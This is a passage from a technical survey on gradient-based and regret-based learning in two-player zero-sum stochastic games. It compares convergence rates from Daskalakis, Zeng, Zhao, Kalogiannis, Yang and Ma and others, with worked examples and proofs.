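$$\Phi(y)=\max_xV(x,y),$$

the most that player 1 can earn against $y$. Player 2 wants to minimize it. If player 1 always played a best response, player 2's ordinary gradient would also be the gradient of $\Phi$, and its small steps would be plain descent on $\Phi$. The fast player only approximates a best response. But its target barely moves between two of its steps, and gradient domination ensures that whenever it is far from a best response it has a slope to climb. Daskalakis and colleagues show that its shortfall is small on average. Gradient domination for player 2 then turns a nearly flat point of $\Phi$ into a nearly optimal policy.

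$\Phi$ can have kinks, so the proof works with a smoothed version of it. In the example, $\Phi$ equals $1-q$ to the left of equilibrium and $q/(1-q/2)$ to the right, and player 1's best response jumps at the kink from never picking A to always picking it. The players' speeds must differ so much because each time player 2 crosses the kink, player 1 has to move from one extreme to the other, starting where its own gradient is close to zero.

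For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the theorem sets player 2's learning rate in proportion to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and player 1's in proportion to $\varepsilon^6$. Player 2 explores with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, and player 1 with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and we ignore the factors that depend on the game, the learning rates are about $3\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$. The guarantee is

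$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_xV(x,y_i)\Big]-V^\star\le\varepsilon,$$

where $y_i$ is player 2's policy in episode $i$, and $V$ and $V^\star$ are averages over the starting states. The number of episodes $N$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the numbers of states and actions, the mismatch coefficient and the inverse of the smallest stopping probability.

This bound covers only the slow player, so player 1's policies may stay far from equilibrium throughout, as they do in the example. To get a good policy for player 1 as well, the players can run the method again with the roles exchanged, which takes twice as many steps. The bound is also on the average loss over the whole run, so it does not guarantee that the last policy is good. The polynomial also has a high degree. Zeng and colleagues estimate from the learning rates that the error falls more slowly than $k^{-1/10.5}$ after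 $k$ steps, so halving it takes at least 1,400 times as many steps. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize the exponents, and later work has improved on them.

Anne Condon found the same pattern in 1990, according to Daskalakis and colleagues. She showed that learners in simple turn-based games can cycle if both switch to best responses in every round, but converge if one uses policy iteration while the other best-responds.

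### A shrinking bonus for random play

Zeng and colleagues change the payoff instead of relying on learning rates alone. Each player receives a bonus whenever it takes an action to which it gave a low probability:

$$J_\tau(x,y)=V(x,y)+\tau\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big[-\log x(a_k\mid s_k)+\log y(b_k\mid s_k)\big].$$

The second logarithm has a plus sign because player 2 wants the total to be low. The weight $\tau$ sets the strength of this entropy regularization. For any $\tau>0$, the new game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players mix over all actions.

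The bonus adds the missing curvature. At the example's regularized equilibrium, the second derivative of each player's own payoff with respect to its own probability is about $-4.5\,\tau$. This curvature pulls both players toward the equilibrium, and with a small enough learning rate the pull outweighs the outward drift. The figures below assume that both players adjust their probabilities directly, at the same speed and with the best learning rate for each $\tau$.

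| Weight $\tau$ | Best learning rate | Steps to halve a small distance | Duality gap in the original game after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 45 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 4,400 | 0.0022 |

A bonus ten times as small brings the players ten times as close to the true equilibrium, and takes a hundred times as long.

Zeng and colleagues therefore start with a large bonus and reduce it as learning proceeds. The players set their probabilities by a softmax. Player 1 updates its policy first, and player 2 then responds to player 1's new policy. In step $k$ the bonus weight is proportional to $k^{-1/3}$ and player 1's learning rate to $k^{-2/3}$. Player 2's learning rate is constant, so player 1 is the slow player here.

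These exponents follow from the analysis with a fixed bonus, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires player 1's learning rate to be at most a multiple of $\tau^2$. The relative progress per step is proportional to that rate times $\tau$, so it is at most proportional to $\tau^3$. A bonus that shrinks like a power of $k$ loses a fraction of about $1/k$ of its weight per step, and the players can keep up with this change if $\tau^3$ is proportional to $1/k$. The remaining error in the original game is proportional to $\tau$, so it falls like $k^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many steps.

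The theorem applies to the last policies, which the 2020 result did not achieve. It bounds two quantities by a multiple of $k^{-1/3}$:

$$V^\star-\min_yV(x_k,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(x_k,y_k)-\min_yV(x_k,y).$$

If the first quantity is small, player 1's policy is safe against every opponent. The second quantity bounds only how much player 2 could still gain against player 1's current policy. If player 1 plays its equilibrium policy in the example, every policy of player 2 is an equally good reply, so the second quantity is zero even if player 2 always picks A. So the two bounds together don't limit the duality gap. With a fixed $\tau$, both regularized errors go to zero, and because best replies in the regularized game are unique, both players converge to the regularized equilibrium.

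The theorem also requires that the players have exact gradients and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. All equilibrium probabilities must stay above a fixed positive number as the bonus shrinks, because the softmax gradient for a rarely used action is tiny. Zeng and colleagues call this last assumption restrictive and suspect that it is an artifact of their proof.

Their simulations support the suspicion. In a game with two states and two actions per player, where both players mix at equilibrium, they ran 50,000 steps with player 1's learning rate set to a tenth of player 2's. With the shrinking bonus, the last policies oscillated at first and converged smoothly after about 10,000 steps. Without the bonus, the last policies did not converge, and the average policies converged more slowly than the regularized method's last policies. A second game violated the assumption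 because it had an equilibrium without randomization. The regularized method converged there too, and so did plain GDA, because neither player's gradient ever changed sign. The simulations provide little evidence about the convergence rate, since both games were very small, the gradients were exact, and the learning rates were constant instead of following the theorem's schedule.

### Nearly solving one player's problem first

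A method can also separate the speeds completely by letting one player finish before the other moves. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2021) do this in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, with a method that closely resembles Hoffman–Karp policy iteration. The method starts from an estimate of each state's value and repeats two stages.

1. In the greedy step, the players learn the local games by gradient-type updates for $T'$ rounds, and player 1 keeps the resulting policy.
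2. In the iteration step, player 1's policy stays fixed while player 2 takes $T$ steps of natural policy gradient towards a best response. The total it reaches becomes the new estimate of the values.

Player 2 faces an ordinary Markov decision process in the iteration step, so the theory for a single learner applies without change. With exact gradients, the amount by which player 1's final policy falls short of the value is at most about

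$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4T'}+\frac{\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}$$

after $K$ repetitions, up to logarithms and coefficients for how unevenly play visits the states. The last term falls quickly. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 repetitions reduce it a hundredfold. If player 2 also receives an entropy bonus in the iteration step, the first term shrinks geometrically in $T$.

With sampled play, the error falls like $T^{-1/2}$ in the number of updates $T$ and like $N^{-1/4}$ in the number of samples per update $N$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples each, or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples in total. According to Zhao and colleagues, the two-speed method of Daskalakis and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is a million samples compared with three trillion. Zhao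 and colleagues' sampled method also works with policies that use features to generalize across states, and its bound doesn't explicitly contain the number of states.

The comparison is not quite even, because Zhao and colleagues train both players centrally and can stop and restart the game at will. They also need a stronger condition on how play spreads over the states, which must hold for every sequence of policies and not just for best responses. In the worst case, their coefficient grows with the number of states. The nested method is a good way to compute a policy for player 1, but two opponents who learn while they play have no reason to take turns holding their policies fixed.

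### Recent bounds and limits

Kalogiannis and colleagues improved the theory in 2025 for convex Markov games, a class that includes Shapley's. They add a quadratic bonus that rewards one player for spreading its play evenly over states and actions, and they analyse two methods that use sampled gradients. The nested method, in which the regularized player takes many steps for each step of the other, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$ iterations. The single-loop method, in which the players alternate single steps with very different learning rates, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

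Both methods return an approximate equilibrium, so the guarantee covers both players, and neither method assumes that the equilibrium is fully mixed. The guarantee applies to the best pair of policies in the run, not necessarily to the last pair. The bonus depends on both players' policies, so a player who sees only its own play can't compute its gradient exactly. The proof still works because the resulting error is proportional to the weight of the bonus, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If both players' payoffs are strongly curved in how often they take each action, the number of iterations grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the single-loop guarantee also covers the last policies. Shapley's games lack this curvature because their payoffs are linear in those frequencies.

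| Method | Gradients | Whose policy the bound covers | Which policy | Cost of an error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues (2020) | Sampled | The slow player's | Average over the run | $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$ samples |
| Zhao and colleagues (2021) | Sampled | Player 1's | Final | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples |
| Zeng and colleagues (2022) | Exact | Player 1's, and player 2's as a reply to it | Last | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps |
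| Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), nested | Sampled | Both players' | Best in the run | $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$ iterations |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), single loop | Sampled | Both players' | Best in the run | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ iterations |

The last column mixes units. Each iteration of Kalogiannis and colleagues' method can use a large batch of sampled games, so the method needs more samples than one would expect from the exponent.

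They tested both methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, where the state is the previous round's pair of actions. Over 100 random starts, the amount by which an opponent could exploit the policies fell to a small positive level set by the bonus. A larger bonus made learning faster but left the final policies more exploitable. Both players used a learning rate of 0.1, so the experiment does not show that they need different learning rates.

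Whether a convergence guarantee requires the players to learn at different speeds depends on the class of problems. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructed a smooth payoff that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for both players and has a single equilibrium. Regularization provides this kind of structure. But from an open set of starting points, equally fast players with infinitely small steps circle forever. They converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium, and other work proves convergence from anywhere if one player is sufficiently slow. Mourrat's payoff does not come from a stochastic game, so equally fast players might still converge in regularized versions of Shapley's games, but a proof would need to use more than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

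Ha (2026) shows in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that when only the fast player's problem satisfies the condition, that player must learn on the order of $\kappa^2$ times as fast as the slow one. The condition number $\kappa$ is large if the fast player's payoff is nearly flat around its best response. With a smaller ratio of learning rates, GDA can fail to find a stationary point even with exact gradients. With a larger one, the slow player just takes longer. At the best ratio, GDA with exact gradients needs on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, and no choice of non-increasing learning rates does better across the whole class of such games.

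The single-loop bound of Kalogiannis and colleagues has this form, $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$. Their bonus is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and gives a curvature of order $\varepsilon^2$, so $\kappa$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. A smoothed variant of GDA from 2022 needs only about $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which would give $\varepsilon^{-4}$, but that bound is for problems without constraints, and policies have to remain valid probabilities. Ha's worst cases are not stochastic games, so plain GDA could be faster on Shapley's games than on the whole class.

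Other work on single-loop methods is less complete or covers different games. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) states without proof that the error should be about $1/t$ after $t$ steps in zero-sum games with a fixed entropy bonus. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) analyses single-loop learning with an entropy bonus among many players who compete in pairs. The method needs no separate equilibrium solver for each state and stage, but it applies to games with a known last round.

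## Does low regret lead to equilibrium?

In a matrix game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. The proof fails in a stochastic game, where no efficient learner can have low regret against every possible opponent. Two players who use the same suitable method can still reach equilibrium on average if they keep regret low in each state's local game and let their value estimates change slowly.

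### The theorem for matrix games

Let the players use mixed strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in rounds $t=1,\dots,T$ of a matrix game with payoff table $M$. Player 1's regret is what it missed by not playing the best fixed strategy, and player 2's regret is what it overpaid:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^1_T=\max_x\sum_t x^\top My_t-\sum_t x_t^\top My_t,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}^2_T=\sum_t x_t^\top My_t-\min_y\sum_t x_t^\top My.$$

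When we add the two, the actual payments cancel. The payoff is linear, so $\sum_t x^\top My_t$ equals $T\,x^\top M\bar y_T$, where $\bar y_T$ is player 2's average strategy, and the same holds for player 1. Hence

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}^1_T+\mathrm{Reg}^2_T}{T}=\max_x x^\top M\bar y_T-\min_y\bar x_T^\top My=\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T).$$

Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, credit the theorem to Freund and Schapire (1999). According to *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025), the theorem underlies most practical methods for solving large zero-sum games.

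In the hundred rounds of the matching game in which player 2 picked A sixty times and the picks matched forty-five times, player 1's regret was 15. If player 1 picked A forty-five times, player 2 would have paid 45 by always picking A, the same as it actually paid, so player 2's regret is 0. The theorem then gives a gap of $(15+0)/100=0.15$. The average strategies pick A with probabilities 0.45 and 0.6, and computing their gap directly also gives $0.05+0.10=0.15$.

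Neither player needs to know how the other learns, because gradient steps keep a player's regret low against any opponent. In the matching game, player 1's payoff has slope $g_t=2y_t-1$ in its own probability of A, where $y_t$ is player 2's probability of A. For any fixed probability $u$, a projected gradient step satisfies

$$(x_{t+1}-u)^2\le(x_t-u)^2-2\eta\,g_t(u-x_t)+\eta^2g_t^2.$$

The payoff is linear in $x$, so $g_t(u-x_t)$ is what player 1 would have gained in round $t$ by playing $u$ instead of $x_t$. Summing over rounds gives $\mathrm{Reg}^1_T\le\frac{1}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}$, and this bound equals $\sqrt T$ when $\eta=1/\sqrt T$. If both players learn this way, the gap of their average strategies is at most $2/\sqrt T$, or 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. Over the same rounds, the distance of their current strategies from equilibrium grows about sevenfold, unless they reach the edge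 of the strategy space first.

When both players use optimistic methods, which take the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, each player's regret stays below a fixed bound however long they play, so the gap of the averages falls like $1/T$. Most of these methods require the size of the payoffs in advance. A few earlier ones don't, but their regret bounds contain a factor that depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large. In February 2026 Tsuchiya and colleagues removed that factor for matrix games.

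### Where the proof fails

In a stochastic game, the total payoff $V(x,y)$ takes the place of $x^\top My$. The actual payments still cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}^1_T+\mathrm{Reg}^2_T}{T}=\max_x\frac1T\sum_tV(x,y_t)-\min_y\frac1T\sum_tV(x_t,y).$$

But $V$ is not linear in a player's policy, so the right side is now the duality gap of a pair of mixtures, not of the average policies. To play a mixture, a player draws one of its past policies at random before the game starts and follows it until the end. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, note that two low-regret learners would reach an approximate equilibrium in such mixtures. To use a mixture, a player would have to store all its past policies, and its play would not be stationary.

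A small game shows that the average policies can be poor even if both regrets are zero. Player 1 first chooses between taking 1/2, which ends the game, and going on to one round of the matching game. We can leave discounting aside, since play lasts at most two rounds. Player 2 always tosses a fair coin. Player 1 alternates between two policies:

- It goes on and tosses a fair coin.
- It takes the 1/2. Its policy for the matching game, which play never reaches, is to pick A.

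The payment is 1/2 on average every time, and neither player could have done better with any fixed policy. Under the average of Player 1's policies, however, Player 1 goes on half the time and then picks A with probability 3/4. Against this policy, Player 2 can always pick B and lower the average payment to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0.375$.

Gradient steps also no longer guarantee low regret, because the bound above relied on a linear payoff. In the example game, play continues with probability 1/2 after A, A. If player 2's probability of A alternates between 0.2 below and 0.2 above its equilibrium level, player 1 would earn 0.604 on average by always picking A, compared with the game's value of 0.562.

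This happens whenever player 2's policies keep varying. Player 1's equilibrium probability $p^\star$ earns exactly the value against all of them, but some other fixed probability earns more. If the slope of player 1's payoff at $p^\star$, averaged over player 2's policies, is not zero, player 1 gains by moving in the uphill direction. If the average slope is zero, the average curvature is still positive, so player 1 gains by moving either way. This is because the curvature against a policy $q$ is the slope times $q/(1-p^\star q/2)$, a factor that increases with $q$, and the slope is positive for high values of $q$. The same reasoning applies to player 2. So if gradient learners circle the equilibrium forever, the sum of their regrets grows in proportion to $T$. In this game, both players' regret per iteration can vanish only if their policies settle at equilibrium.

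The players could instead measure regret in each state's local game, where payoffs are linear. But the local game changes whenever the value estimates change. Suppose the value estimate $w$ in the example alternates between 0.4 and 0.7 while player 2's probability $q$ of A alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. Picking A earns player 1 $q(1+w/2)$, or 0.5625 on average. Computing the payoff from the average payoff table and player 2's average strategy would give 0.5738. More rounds do not remove this error as long as the table and the strategy fluctuate together.

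Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) describe the underlying obstacle in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. A player who considers a different policy must also consider different future states. How often those states come up depends on the opponents' policies, which keep changing and are hidden from the player.

### Can a learner have low regret against any opponent?

Gradient steps achieve low regret in matrix games. For stochastic games, researchers have found two barriers. One is computational, because the player has the information it needs but can't process it in a reasonable time. The other is statistical, because play reveals too little, however much the player computes. The results concern games of $H$ rounds that the players repeat for $K$ episodes, with policies that may depend on the state and the round number. Player 1 can learn a best response efficiently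 if the opponent keeps one such policy throughout. The barriers arise when the opponent changes its policy between episodes or bases its actions on its memory of earlier rounds in the same episode.

Bai, Jin and Yu proved in 2020 that a fast low-regret method for a certain game, with two states and two actions per player, would also solve a problem called learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner must find a hidden set of positions in strings of bits. It sees example strings and is told, with occasional errors, whether each has an odd number of ones in those positions. Nobody knows a fast method for this problem, which is why cryptographers rely on it. The result holds even if the opponent fixes its sequence of policies in advance.

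Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved a statistical barrier for a player who doesn't see the opponent's actions. In their construction, a secret string of $H$ bits determines the right action in every round. The opponent randomizes its policy in every episode, so the states player 1 passes through tell it nothing. The only useful signal is the last payment, which is high only if all $H$ actions were right. Player 1 must in effect try out $2^H$ strings, about a trillion for $H=40$. The regret of any method is at least of the order of

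$$\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\}.$$

Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't remove the statistical barrier. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), the opponent draws one of only $H$ policies at random in each episode. Player 1 sees the actions but not which policy the opponent drew, so it faces a decision process with a hidden variable. Its regret is at least of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$.

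The statistical barrier no longer applies if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Liu, Wang and Jin give a method for this case whose regret grows like $\sqrt K$, measured against the best policy that uses only the state and the round number. But the method stores a probability for every deterministic policy, and a game with ten states, ten rounds and two actions has $2^{100}$ of them. Liu, Wang and Jin also show that no fast method exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, which most researchers think is very unlikely. This holds even if player 1 knows all the rules and the opponent draws from a small, known set of policies.

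### Why these barriers do not rule out equilibrium

In the last of these results, player 1 could easily compute an equilibrium policy. It knows the rules, so it can work backwards from the final round, solving one matrix game per state and round. It would earn at least the game's value on average against any opponent. The hard part is exploiting an opponent who plays badly, which two players looking for an equilibrium don't need to do.

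The barriers also depend on an opponent whose behaviour hides information player 1 needs. When both players run the same method, its designer controls how both of them change. Tian and colleagues make this point about their own lower bound, and Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) make it about the hardness results in general in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*. Bai, Jin and Yu's result still rules out the simplest plan, which is to take a fast method with low regret against every opponent and have both players use it. Methods with a weaker guarantee can still work, at least in zero-sum games. In games that are not zero-sum, players who learn independently face computational barriers even if they all use the same method.

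### A regret minimizer in every state

*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) gives a general recipe for games of $H$ rounds. For each round $h$ and state $s$, the players keep a table $M_h^t(s)$, their estimate of the local game after $t$ iterations. In each iteration, they do two things in every state, working backwards from the last round:

1. Each player updates its mixed strategy, $x_h^t(s)$ or $y_h^t(s)$, with a low-regret method for matrix games, treating the tables so far as the games it has played.
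2. The players move each entry of the table part of the way towards its new target, the payment now plus the payoff of the current strategies in the next round's local games:

$$M_h^t(s)_{ab}=(1-\alpha_t)\,M_h^{t-1}(s)_{ab}+\alpha_t\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\;x_{h+1}^t(s')^\top M_{h+1}^t(s')\,y_{h+1}^t(s')\Big].$$

If $\alpha_t=1$, the table always shows what the current policies would earn, so it changes abruptly whenever they do. The slow version uses $\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}$, which starts at 1 and shrinks, reaching 0.1 by the hundredth iteration when $H=10$.

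Each table is then a weighted average of all past targets. Iteration $i$ has the weight

$$\alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j),$$

and the weights sum to 1. After $T$ iterations, the players average their strategies in every state with the same weights, so player 1 ends with $\hat x_h(s)=\sum_t\alpha_T^t\,x_h^t(s)$. The weights favour recent iterations, because the early strategies answered poor tables. With $H=10$, the latest tenth of the iterations carries about 69% of the weight, and the whole first half carries about 0.05%.

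The proof follows the errors backwards through the game. Let $M_h^\star(s)$ be the true local game and $\delta_h^t$ the largest error in any entry of the round-$h$ tables. Let $\mathrm{reg}_h^t$ be the largest weighted regret of either player in any state of round $h$. The error in a table comes from the payoffs of the next round's local games. Take one of those games and drop the state from the notation. Player 2's regret there is at most $\mathrm{reg}_{h+1}^t$, so

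$$\sum_i\alpha_t^i\,x_{h+1}^{i\top}M_{h+1}^i\,y_{h+1}^i\le\min_y\sum_i\alpha_t^i\,x_{h+1}^{i\top}M_{h+1}^i\,y+\mathrm{reg}_{h+1}^t.$$

Replacing every $M_{h+1}^i$ on the right with the true table $M_{h+1}^\star$ changes the sum by at most $\sum_i\alpha_t^i\delta_{h+1}^i$. What remains is the least that player 1's average strategy can earn in the true local game, which can't exceed its value. Player 1's regret gives a matching lower bound. Together they give

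$$\delta_h^t\le\mathrm{reg}_{h+1}^t+\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_t^i\,\delta_{h+1}^i.$$

The last round's tables contain only payments, so they have no error. The error in each earlier round's tables is at most a weighted average of the next round's past errors, plus the next round's regret. The gap of the averaged policies is at most a constant times the sum, over the $H$ rounds, of these errors and the players' regrets.

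The weights matter because the inherited errors accumulate. Suppose the error in round $h+1$ falls like $1/i$. An equal-weight average of $1,\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac1t$ is about $(\log t)/t$, so each round of the game could add another factor of $\log t$. With the weights above, the average is at most $(1+\tfrac1H)\tfrac1t$, and the factors of $1+\tfrac1H$ from all $H$ rounds multiply to less than $e\approx2.72$.

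### From $T^{-5/6}$ to $1/T$

Any matrix-game method with low weighted regret works in this recipe, and the speed of convergence depends on how good the method is. The rates below are for averaged policies and omit logarithms and factors that depend on $H$. In every case, each player sees what each of its actions would earn against the opponent's current strategy.

| Method in each state | Source | Duality gap after $T$ iterations |
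|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent-ascent | *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Hedge (probabilities grow exponentially with past payoffs) | *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge | *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* | $T^{-5/6}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge, with a separate value estimate for each player | *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* | $T^{-1}$ |
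| Optimistic Hedge, unmodified | Yang and Ma | $T^{-1}$ |

Plain gradient descent-ascent therefore finds an equilibrium of a stochastic game if the value estimates change slowly and the players use their average strategies, even though it spirals outward in the matching game.

The exponent 5/6 comes from a trade-off in the learning rate $\eta$. The 2022 analysis bounds each player's regret after $t$ iterations by a multiple of $\frac{1}{\eta t}+\eta^5$. Setting $\eta$ near $T^{-1/6}$ makes both terms about $T^{-5/6}$ after $T$ iterations. Halving the gap then takes 2.3 times as many iterations, compared with four times at the older rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

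Yang and Ma (2022), in *$O(T^{-1})$ Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, proved that a constant learning rate is enough. In each state, player 1 plays

$$x_h^t(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{w_t}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}w_i\,g^i(a)+w_t\,g^{t-1}(a)\Big]\Big),\qquad g^i=M_h^i(s)\,y_h^i(s),$$

where $w_i=\alpha_t^i/\alpha_t^1$. The vector $g^i$ holds the payoffs of player 1's actions in iteration $i$. The last term in the brackets is the optimistic one, since it counts the latest payoffs again as a forecast of the next. Player 2 does the same with the signs reversed.

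Each player's regret depends on how much its opponent's strategy moves, because movement spoils the forecast. Let $D$ be the weighted sum of the squared changes in both players' strategies. Up to factors that depend on the game, and for a small enough learning rate, Yang and Ma show that

$$\text{one player's regret}\;\le\;\frac1t+\eta D,\qquad\text{sum of both regrets}\;\le\;\frac1t-\eta D.$$

The recursion for $\delta_h^t$ uses the larger of the two regrets, so we need a bound on $D$. In a matrix game, this is easy to find because the sum of the regrets equals the duality gap of the average strategies times the number of rounds, so it can't be negative. The upper bound on the sum then gives $\eta D \le 1/t$, and each player's regret is at most of order $1/t$.

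In a stochastic game, the sum of the two players' regrets can be negative because the payoff tables change between iterations. For example, row A might give player 1 a payoff of 1 in the first iteration and 0 in the second, while row B gives 0 and then 1. If player 1 picks A and then B, it collects 2. Either fixed row would have collected 1, so player 1's regret is −1. If player 2's choices don't affect the payoffs, player 2's regret is 0, and the sum is −1.

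Yang and Ma's key step is to show that the sum is never far below zero:

$$\mathrm{reg}^{1}+\mathrm{reg}^{2}\ge-2\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\,\delta_h^i.$$

To see why, put the true table $M_h^\star$ in place of every estimate. This changes the sum by at most the right-hand side. With a single fixed table, the sum is a duality gap and therefore at least zero. So the regrets can only be negative to the extent that the tables are still wrong. Using this limit on $D$, Yang and Ma bound the larger regret by $\frac ct+\frac1H\sum_i\alpha_t^i\delta_h^i$, where $c$ depends on $H$ and the numbers of actions. The recursion becomes

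$$\delta_h^t\le\frac ct+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_t^i\,\delta_{h+1}^i.$$

The factor $1+\frac1H$ appears once here and again in the weighted average of $1/i$. The product of these factors over $H$ rounds is less than $e^2\approx7.4$, so all the errors fall like $1/t$.

With payments between 0 and 1, the final bound on the gap is $2560\,H^5\log(AB)/T$ at the best learning rate the theorem allows. For ten rounds and ten actions per player, this guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 12 billion iterations. Yang and Ma think the dependence on $H$ can be improved, but there is little room to improve the dependence on $T$, since $1/T$ is already close to the best possible in matrix games.

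*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* tests slow value updates in a simulated game with two rounds, four states and two actions per player, where payments in the first round are about a tenth as large as those in the second. In runs of up to ten million iterations, the gap fell like $T^{-0.57}$ with Hedge and like $T^{-0.84}$ with optimistic Hedge at the learning rate from the theorem. Independent natural policy gradient, which amounts to Hedge with eager value updates ($\alpha_t=1$), didn't seem to converge with a constant learning rate, and with a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ its gap fell only like $T^{-0.31}$. The second round's strategies kept oscillating, and the first round's strategies hovered around a point away from equilibrium. The game was designed to provoke this, so the test shows that eager updates can fail but doesn't measure how often they do.

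### Later refinements

The rate for averaged policies has not changed since. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* still cited $1/T$ in September 2026. Newer work extends it to other settings. For Shapley's own games, which have no last round, *Optimizing over Multiple Distributions under Generalized Quasar-Convexity Condition* (2024) gives a method that needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) reach a rate of $(\log T)/T$ in games that are not zero-sum, for a weaker equilibrium in which the players' actions may be correlated. A separate line of work studies the policies currently in use instead of their averages.

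Other recent work returns to a player who can't choose its opponent. Such a player can pursue a weaker goal, earning only the value of the game. Its regret is then the sum of $V^\star-V(x_k,y_k)$ over the $K$ episodes. Tian and colleagues achieved regret of order $K^{2/3}$ without seeing the opponent's actions, also using a regret minimizer in every state and slow value updates. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) kept that rate for the worst case and improved it to $\sqrt K$ for an opponent who never changes policy. It used a stricter benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent can use only the strategies it played in each state.

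Slow value updates limit these methods. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose player 1's loss in a state is zero in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and one in each of the last 10,000. The running average of the loss never rises above 0.01, so the estimates passed back to the previous round add up to at most 100, while the actual loss is 10,000. Faster updates would shorten the lag but make the estimates noisier. Such jumps don't occur when both players learn gradually.

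Their own algorithm, published in November 2026, reaches a regret of about $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ against any opponent, and no method can improve on the $\sqrt K$ growth. The bound holds even if the opponent sees player 1's policy before choosing its own. If the opponent always plays a best response, the bound implies that player 1's policies are close to optimal on average. The algorithm keeps a weight for each of up to $(HK+1)^S$ candidate tables of future losses, which is about $10^{40}$ for ten states, ten rounds and a thousand episodes. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same regret.

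## Do optimistic gradient steps converge?

Near a fully mixed equilibrium, optimistic gradient steps make gradient descent-ascent (GDA) spiral inward instead of outward. In 2021 researchers proved that these steps also converge from any starting point in Shapley's games if the players' value estimates change slowly. Without slowly changing value estimates, convergence has been proved in general only close to equilibrium.

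### Correcting the rotation

GDA spirals outward because each player reacts to a gradient that is already out of date when it moves. In optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), each player guesses that the next gradient will equal the latest one, and takes an extra step on that guess before it plays. Player 1 keeps a base policy $\hat x_t$ and plays $x_t$:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\mathcal P(\hat x_t+\eta g_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathcal P(\hat x_{t+1}+\eta g_t),$$

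where $g_t$ is its gradient at the policies played in step $t$. Player 2 does the same with the signs reversed. L. D. Popov published the method in 1980 under another name. Away from the edges, where projection changes nothing, the two lines combine into

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta g_t+\eta\,(g_t-g_{t-1}).$$

The last term is the correction. If the gradient is falling, the player moves less far than it would under GDA.

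In the example game, the starting point $p=q=1/2$ is a distance of 0.087 from equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, the first step is an ordinary GDA step because there is no earlier gradient to use, and it raises the distance to 0.090. A second GDA step would raise it to 0.093, but the optimistic step lowers it to 0.088.

The long-run behaviour near equilibrium follows from a short calculation. There the cross derivative is 2.523 and each player's own second derivative is zero. Write $d_t=(p_t-p^\star)+i\,(q_t-p^\star)$ for the players' position as a complex number, and let $a=2.523\,\eta$. GDA gives $d_{t+1}=(1-ia)\,d_t$, and OGDA gives

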